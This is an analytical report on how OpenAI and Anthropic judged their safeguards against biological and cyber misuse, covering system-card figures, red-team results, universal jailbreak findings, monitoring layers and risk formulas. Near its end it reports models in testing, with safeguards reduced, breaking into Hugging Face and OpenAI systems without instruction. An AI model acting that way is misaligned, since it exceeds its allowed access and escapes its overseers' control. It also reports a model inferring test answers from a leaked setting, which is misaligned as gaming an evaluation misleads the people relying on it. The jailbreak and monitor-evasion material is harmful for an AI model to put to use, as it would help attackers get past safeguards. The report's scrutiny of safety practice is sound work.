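The first review concerned ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It decided to treat the model as High anyway.

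The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent beat its predecessors on 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that rarely appears in print, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, chose ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

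OpenAI also gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that almost never refused. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, particularly for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI was cautious mainly because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model had improved only slightly, but the improvements could add up. This is a good reason for caution, because a company that checked only the size of the latest improvement might never notice that it had crossed the threshold.

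The caution also made SAG's decision easier. If ChatGPT agent couldn't meaningfully help a novice, a complete failure of its safeguards would have done little damage. The release was therefore a less demanding test of OpenAI's standard than releasing a model known to have High capability would be.

### The threat model

OpenAI worked with outside biologists and biosecurity specialists to describe, step by step, how an attacker might use the model. They called a step "critical" if failing at it would stop the attacker or cause a long delay, and if AI could help a great deal with it. The main route came from OpenAI's threshold and involved a novice trying to produce and use a known biological threat. The specialists added a second route, in which the model helps an expert.

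Almost all the rest of OpenAI's case depends on its conclusion that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. This is why OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It also makes banning accounts useful, because OpenAI has time to ban attackers before they finish.

The assumption is more convincing for a novice, who needs help at nearly every step, than for an expert such as a trained virologist, who might be stuck on only one or two. OpenAI said it had mitigated the second route before launch, but it ran its main human study on people without biological training.

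OpenAI sorted biological content into three grades. It trained the model to refuse to provide content that had almost no use except making weapons, and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with research that could serve either medicine or an attack. The model could still explain general science.

### The filters and what they caught

Training alone didn't make ChatGPT agent safe enough. OpenAI found that the model gave safe responses 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, and 96.9% of the time on a sample that resembled real traffic but was harder than usual.

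Two filters therefore checked every conversation. The first was fast and flagged any biology content for the second, a slower AI model that judged whether a response was too dangerous to show. OpenAI measured each filter's recall, the share of relevant material it caught, and its precision, the share of what it flagged that was relevant.

| Filter | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
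| Fast topic filter | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Slower reasoning filter | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Together, the two filters would catch about 80% of dangerous material (0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) if their recall figures applied to the same messages and their errors were independent. The real figure could be quite different. OpenAI tested the reasoning filter on hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so it should do better on ordinary misuse, but it might do worse against an attacker with a new technique.

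In the test, more than a third of what the reasoning filter flagged was harmless, so its precision was below two-thirds. OpenAI accepted that the filters would block some safe answers to legitimate users because it preferred this to missing dangerous ones.

OpenAI disclosed that it set the topic filter to catch at least 95% of biology content. It published no minimum for the reasoning filter, so readers can't tell whether that filter's result of 83.8% met OpenAI's expectations.

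Account bans were the third layer. OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned every red-teamer who had been active. This result is encouraging, but red-teamers trying to extract as much as possible in a short time are probably easier to spot than someone who spreads questions over months and several accounts.

OpenAI also listed "access control" among its claims, which here meant preventing theft of the version of the model that doesn't refuse. The card describes the types of security measures but gives no test results. A programme to give vetted scientists fuller access was still in preparation, so the case for the public product relied on robustness and monitoring.

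### Red-teaming and the novice study

OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI reviewed those 16 submissions and either fixed the problem behind each one or decided that its policy allowed the content.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers of the safeguards but not all of them. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

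To see whether novices could get useful help from the protected product, OpenAI hired contractors with scientific training outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous agents, one with ordinary web search and the other with ChatGPT agent. On each quiz, some contractors used the model and others did not.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
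|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI concluded that the model hadn't had a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The data support that conclusion but don't rule out a smaller effect. The published margins of error imply that the true difference on the first quiz could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

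The bigger problem is that the study lasted an hour, while attackers in the threat model have weeks or months. In that time, someone could learn which questions get through, try published jailbreaks and return to the steps that went wrong. OpenAI admits that the exercise is an imperfect proxy for real conditions and calls it "some additional reassurance". That description is fair, but OpenAI later relied on the study more heavily than it implies.

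### The seven universal attacks

The most serious findings came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI gave the institute information that ordinary users don't have, such as the text of OpenAI's biological policy and the reasoning of its filters. The institute began by testing o3 and an early version of the defences. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

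OpenAI reports that it patched all seven. When it published the card, it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further testing, so the institute had not confirmed that the patches worked. OpenAI's claim also didn't cover attacks that nobody had found yet.

It is hard to know how worrying the seven universal attacks are. The institute kept finding them, so more probably remain. But it had a large advantage over a real attacker, who would have to work out the policy by trial and error while risking a ban. Each repair should also have made the next attack harder to find. OpenAI didn't publish how many hours each attack took, which would have shown whether this was happening.

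### Why OpenAI found the remaining risk acceptable

OpenAI acknowledged that "there is a risk of previously unknown universal jailbreaks being discovered after deployment". It believed this risk was sufficiently minimised, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who sought dangerous content might get banned, and OpenAI expected to find and respond to any jailbreaks that became public.

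The first two reasons support each other, because bans make a long search harder. The third is weaker, because rewards only uncover jailbreaks that researchers choose to report, and watching social media only uncovers those that people post about. Neither catches a careful attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret. OpenAI also looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic, but a technique that gets past the filters may be hard to find that way.

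OpenAI listed four smaller risks as well:

- Experts disagree about where to draw the line on some research, so the policy might allow something dangerous. OpenAI thought it more likely that the policy was too strict.
- A user might assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. OpenAI rated this risk low because novices had gained no significant uplift in the quizzes.
- Forbidden material might appear briefly while the model was working, before a filter blocked the final answer. OpenAI doubted that it would be detailed enough to matter.
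- The planned programme for vetted scientists might admit the wrong people. OpenAI considered its vetting strict enough to make this risk minimal.

The second answer is the least convincing because collecting fragments across many sessions takes time, and people have very little opportunity to do it in a one-hour quiz.

The card is a public summary of the Safeguards Report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. The card says the internal report informed SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient, but it doesn't describe SAG's discussion, any disagreement among its members or any extra tests they requested. SAG must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, but OpenAI doesn't mention that risk in its published reasons for judging the safeguards sufficient.

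The ChatGPT agent case largely supports the complaint on Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, that OpenAI's standard is too vague. OpenAI published a lot of evidence and a coherent argument, which critics can examine point by point. But readers can't tell from the system card whether SAG would have found the safeguards insufficient if the reasoning filter had caught 70% of the hard cases instead of 84%, or if one of the seven attacks had still worked.

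### What changed with GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes that model as still "on the cusp" of the capability. This time, the company chose the rating mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the threat model and both filters. It didn't retest the filters, and reported the same recall and precision figures as before. But a filter's performance can depend on the model whose answers it classifies. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give partial, high-level answers to sensitive questions that older models would have refused to answer. These answers may be harder to classify than a refusal or a complete recipe.

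The release was also the first time OpenAI offered a model it treated as High in biology through its API, the service that lets outside developers build products on its models. When a dangerous question arrives through the API, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. Developers don't have to use the identifier at first, but OpenAI may revoke their access if they refuse to use it after repeated harmful requests.

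Most of the new evidence came from red-teaming:

- Nineteen biologists attacked the API for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for weapons, and that its filter would have blocked those three.
- Participants on a platform belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. Its filter would have blocked 58, and it decided that the other two weren't really violations.
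- FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found a possible way past the whole system, but one that made the model's answers much worse.

UK AISI found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the jailbreak "is being patched", so it had not yet been fixed when the company published its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI argued that in practice anyone developing the jailbreak would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned.

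In effect, OpenAI used its monitoring claim to make up for a failure of its robustness claim, as its framework allows. But the argument applies only to someone who develops the jailbreak themselves. Someone who got the finished technique from another person wouldn't need the failed attempts, so they would trigger far fewer alerts. The release was reasonable only if the technique stayed secret until the patch was ready. Secrecy may well have been likely, since the institute had found the technique with privileged information and had no reason to leak it.

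The written justification in the GPT-5 card is almost word for word the one for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI removed the point about material appearing while the model works and added one about the API. It again cited the novice study to show that users couldn't gain much from many small answers, although the card's safeguard tests include no new study of this kind. OpenAI also gave little detail about FAR.AI's findings. It wrote that its discussion of residual risk would outline any vulnerabilities it hadn't fixed, but that discussion contains only general categories.

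### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Over the following year OpenAI added new layers of safeguards. With GPT-5.6 Sol it introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears it. OpenAI also opened its programme for vetted life-science organisations, which gives it a real basis for the third claim, trust-based access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model it evaluated on medicinal chemistry and genomics, lists trust-based access first among the safeguards.

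GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, rated Critical for cybersecurity but still High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model exceeded the warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative.

Astra refused so many questions that OpenAI had to count refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate of its ability. This raised its score on the test of practical know-how from 63% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. OpenAI still described the High rating as a precaution that studies in real laboratories might overturn. So 14 months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still hadn't established that its models could do what the safeguards were there to prevent.

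OpenAI also checked whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human help. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It retired an older test after discovering that the name of a setting left visible in the test environment let some versions of the model infer how many correct answers each question had.

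The evidence about safeguards was stronger than in 2025, at least for the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested these refusals by running a set of attacks with the filters switched off. Astra resisted 98.2% of the attacks involving the most severe biological requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. The gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI designed the attacks to beat earlier models of Sol's generation. Half of the attacks came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the test.

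SecureBio's independent test found a smaller improvement. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Its answers to the other 17% of requests it should have refused may not all be dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that such answers vary a good deal in risk.

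OpenAI ran large automated searches for jailbreaks in both biology and cybersecurity, and hired four private organisations to look for more. None of them found a jailbreak that both got past the policy and left the model's abilities intact enough to count. This result is better than in 2025, when UK AISI found seven attacks, but the testers, methods and criteria differed, so comparing the results doesn't show how much safer the system had become.

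### How much of the reasoning OpenAI published

OpenAI's stated goal became more modest. For ChatGPT agent, it claimed that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. For Astra, it wrote that it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". It thinks some jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

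In 2025, OpenAI claimed that users couldn't do severe harm. In 2026, it claimed only to slow them down, which is more honest and probably what the safeguards were doing all along. But the formal standard still required OpenAI to find that the risk was sufficiently minimised, as it had in 2025.

The Astra card also has no equivalent of the 2025 sections that listed the remaining risks and gave a reason for accepting each. OpenAI explains why a single unsafe answer worries it less than repeated help, then reports that its internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision. OpenAI published more test results than in 2025 but less of its reasoning from them to the decision.

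| Release | Why OpenAI treated it as High | Main evidence on safeguards | Published reasons for accepting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains on models already near the threshold | Filter tests, novice study, outside red-teaming | A section on each remaining risk |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | To be ready for later updates | Reused filter results, new red-teaming | Nearly the same section, with the API added |
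| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three of four tests above the warning level | New refusal tests, automated attacks, outside red-teaming | A general explanation within the threat model |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Same rating as their GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-5.6 safeguards, new refusal tests | The finding of sufficiency |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models, on 22 September with the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. Without filters, Luna resisted 73.0% of the severe biological attacks that Astra almost always resisted. Luna is also less capable, so a successful jailbreak should help an attacker less. Even so, Luna's safety depends more on the filters than Astra's does, and the published material doesn't explain how SAG took that into account.

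### The fault SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It had also begun to explore a wider range of biological abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one new test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another new test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

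On 26 October, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside organization, several versions of the model to test, including one with the biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material. Earlier models had refused such requests even without filters.

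SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to those versions would not have found the problem.

This is a good reason to test each layer separately, since a working filter can hide the fact that a model has stopped refusing. It also shows the risk of relying on evidence from an earlier model. Refusals that had worked in GPT-6 Astra largely failed on this task in an early version of its successor. OpenAI corrected the fault less than three weeks before release, and did so because an outside group had looked for it.

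## How much jailbreak resistance is enough?

To judge whether a model resists jailbreaks well enough, a developer has to estimate how often safeguard failures would lead to attacks that wouldn't otherwise have succeeded. The number of jailbreaks that testers find, as in OpenAI's biology reviews, doesn't measure that risk.

### From a jailbreak to an estimate of risk

A simple version of the estimate multiplies four factors:

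Added successful attacks per year = people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of not being stopped in time × uplift

Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help (all the figures in this example are invented). Of these, 30% get past the safeguards for long enough to learn what they need, and 20% of those are not stopped in time. The model's help raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. The model then adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 successful attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. If an average attack killed 1,000 people, the model would add an expected 60 deaths a year.

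Halving any factor halves the result. In practice the factors matter differently because some are much more uncertain than others.

| Factor | Plausible range (invented) | Added attacks per year, if the rest stay the same | How a developer could estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 2 to 200 | 0.006 to 0.6 | Banned accounts and threat intelligence |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 3% to 100% | 0.006 to 0.2 | Red-teaming |
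| Chance of not being stopped in time | 5% to 100% | 0.015 to 0.3 | Tests of monitoring, plus guesses about the police |
| Uplift | 0.5 to 20 percentage points | 0.006 to 0.24 | Trials on written plans and laboratory tasks |

How much jailbreak resistance is enough depends most on how many people try to jailbreak the model, which testing the model cannot measure. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, but only by people it had observed. If a company catches few would-be attackers, there may be few to catch, or it may be missing most of them.

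Uplift is almost as hard to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio, about 2.5, was a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic said it couldn't convert scores on a written plan into a probability of making a weapon because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the test tasks only stand in for the dangerous ones.

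Red-teaming therefore measures one factor fairly well, but the level of resistance a model needs depends on the other three. Suppose the company in the example would accept 0.01 added attacks a year. It could then let at most 5% of attackers get past the safeguards. If 200 people tried instead of 20, that maximum would fall to 0.5%. With 20 attackers and an uplift of 0.25 percentage points instead of 5, the model would meet the company's limit with no resistance to jailbreaks.

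The factors can also change together. A universal jailbreak posted online would let nearly everyone past the filters and leave the company with fewer failed attempts to notice. It might also attract people who wouldn't have tried before. If all 20 people got through and nobody stopped any of them, the model would add one successful attack a year, about 17 times the original estimate.

### A safety case with numbers

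*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published method of this kind. Its example is a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that, with safeguards, the model adds no more expected harm than a threshold T, such as a number of deaths a year. The developer sets T by converting the risk levels in its safety framework into a number. The method therefore requires a company to state how much risk it will accept, which most frameworks avoid.

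Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get answers, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they fulfilled in a given number of hours. Because real bans would interrupt the test, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

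The red-teamers earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards. They own no shares in the developer, because shareholders might profit from a release that a successful attack would delay.

The uplift model treats safeguards as a source of delay. An attacker who has to keep looking for jailbreaks needs longer to finish, and some attackers will give up. For each scenario, Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm as

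R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model, subtracts the second result from the first, and compares the difference with T.

To find p(t) for the safeguarded model, the developer starts with the model that never refuses and adds the time spent evading safeguards:

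p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker needs, Q is the number they can usefully make in a day, and E(r) is the number of days they spend getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 60 days without safeguards (these figures are invented too). If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 150 days.

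Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that takes 60 days with an unsafeguarded model and 150 days with a safeguarded one. Half would persist for 60 days but only a tenth for 150, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. On average, there would be one successful attack a year without safeguards (20 × 0.5 × 0.1) and 0.2 with them (20 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 0.05 attacks a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguarded model adds 0.15.

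After release, red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks, including any that people share online or sell. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, then tested it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed T because novices need time to make progress. The simulation assumed, probably optimistically, that the jailbreak wouldn't encourage more people to try.

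Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit some of its assumptions are false, although they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. One assumption is that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. They also say their safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer wouldn't have time to respond.

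The method's main advantage is that critics can see which number to dispute. Its main weakness is that many steps have only "expert assessment" as evidence, so the final figure can look much more certain than it is.

### What Anthropic set out to stop

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether real safeguards were good enough, and it did so without a number. It released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections of its old policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company hadn't established that the model needed these protections but couldn't rule it out.

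The policy required safeguards to be robust to persistent misuse, but Anthropic had not set a red-teaming pass mark for this, because it thought the right one would depend on how well it could monitor for jailbreaks and how quickly it could respond to them. The company added in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in them.

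Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities largely intact, especially those anyone could find with an internet search. At the time, such jailbreaks were widely available for most AI models. Like OpenAI, Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Anthropic did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only some requests, or to keep people from learning single, commonly available facts. It also worried less about jailbreaks that greatly reduce the quality of the model's answers. These choices are reasonable if attackers need sustained help.

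Anthropic had no confident view of how likely someone was to get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without the model, but it provisionally left this scenario out of its main analysis. This omission matters more as models improve, because a better model can do more of the work in response to one request. The new filters also covered only biological weapons at first, although the capability threshold included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

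Anthropic acknowledged stricter readings of its policy, which would have required it to guard against every path to harm or stop every attack. It rejected them because it considered the burden disproportionate. This is partly fair, since no filter could stop every attack. But "significant obstacles" is a much weaker phrase than "robust", and the company was interpreting its own rule when it wanted to release a product under it.

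### The evidence for Anthropic's decision

Anthropic had run a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of its filters. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Anthropic warned that the filters it was releasing might be weaker, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

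Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. This is encouraging, but eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. Anthropic also cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade a model's answers less.

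To repair its filters, Anthropic generated examples similar to reported jailbreaks and trained the filters on them. In a test on old red-teaming data, this cut the attackers' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

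From all this, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". This is the closest the company came to saying how much failure it would accept. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. An attacker who needs weeks of help might get all of it if those days were consecutive, but would get little if they were scattered and each required finding a different jailbreak.

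By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the launch, a much better result than it had predicted. But it had been slower than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers reported privately. It had also given less priority to offline monitoring, the slower review of past conversations meant to catch what the live filters missed, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It still rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

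### How hard are current models to jailbreak?

Testers still find jailbreaks in the best-protected models, but they usually have to work much harder than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. For some kinds of harmful request, it also finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

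Seven hours would add very little to a weapons project that lasts for months. But the figure is for experts, and a novice might take far longer or never succeed. The time also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reported that testers of one model needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that publishes only its biology results may therefore give a misleading impression of how well its model resists other kinds of misuse.

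Davies found that a model's general ability had little to do with how well it resisted jailbreaks. The improvements came from the effort and money that developers put into safeguards. The results therefore differ greatly between companies. FAR.AI, the research group that had tested ChatGPT agent, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, gives these results:

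| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Even $14,000 isn't prohibitive for a novice attacker, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with up to $30,000 to spend. The comparison is rough, because most novices couldn't build FAR.AI's tools, but a skilled attacker might spend less than FAR.AI estimated. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so it describes its results as a floor and doesn't certify any model as secure.

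The gap between companies is hard to excuse on technical grounds. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence that another developer already uses. Defences can also add little to computing costs. Anthropic says its newer filters add about 1%, and that its testers haven't found a universal jailbreak for them.

Other results from 2026 are less reassuring about the leaders. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of starting its tests, according to the trade publication CybersecAsia. OpenAI then added more detection systems to GPT-5.6. An attacker without the institute's skill and access could need weeks to find such a jailbreak. The automated method is more worrying because anyone who obtained it wouldn't need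 the same skill.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that in November the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots that had initially refused. The result shows that a refusal often isn't final. Whether the safeguards failed by Anthropic's standard depends on how dangerous the answers were and whether the investigators could have kept getting them for weeks.

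### Can layers make up for what testers miss?

The main objection to all this evidence is that red-teamers may miss jailbreaks that other attackers would find. Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at random and every attacker were as good as those testers, this would give 95% confidence that attackers would find fewer than about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). A million people using a public product could together spend 1,000 hours on it within minutes. In Anthropic's later public challenge, four people got the model to answer every question, although the filters and questions weren't identical to those in the earlier test.

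CybersecAsia reported that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model.

Developers argue that a jailbreak alone isn't enough for an attack, because the attacker also has to evade the monitors, keep an account open and finish before the company fixes the weakness. This argument is good in principle, and it is why OpenAI could release GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak. But it works only if the layers of defense fail independently. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same fault disables both.

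The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a fault of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 workers at outside vendors rated and tested Claude without its biological filters. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody would have seen a warning. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

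Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. The lapse therefore probably did little harm, but no red-team exercise against the public product could have found it. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment, supported by the developer's own commitments and the unlikelihood of an outsider removing them, but here the developer had removed them by mistake.

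Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. That inference is right and applies to other developers too, so a company's estimate of its residual risk should allow for the possibility that some safeguards aren't running.

Fast patching works only if the company learns of the jailbreak. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and by February 2026 more than 100 people a month were looking for one. It argues that an attacker could keep a jailbreak to themselves for long only by finding it well before any of these people did. It also argues that many jailbreaks exploit the same weaknesses, so one repair may block several. This makes a long-lived secret jailbreak less likely, especially for a novice, but gives less protection against an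 expert, who may need only a few answers.

Patches also protect against less than their reported success rates may suggest. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a filter that, it said, blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known attack, and an automated method could produce others faster than staff can study them. A developer can show that its jailbreak resistance is enough only if finding, reporting and repairing a jailbreak usually takes less time than an attacker needs to exploit it. A ten-day repair is quick compared with a biological weapons project that takes several months, but far too slow to stop a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

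## How was a model with Critical cyber capability cleared for release?

Cyberattacks can be very quick, so the safeguards on a model that is very good at hacking have to work from the day of its release. In August 2026, OpenAI had to judge such a model, GPT-6 Astra, the first it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that it might be at the Critical level.

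### The breach at Hugging Face

The events leading up to the decision began with other models, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July while working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full danger, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

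OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Those safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for capability tests without the usual refusals, so a test can be more dangerous than the release it is meant to inform, and it happens before there is a release to approve.

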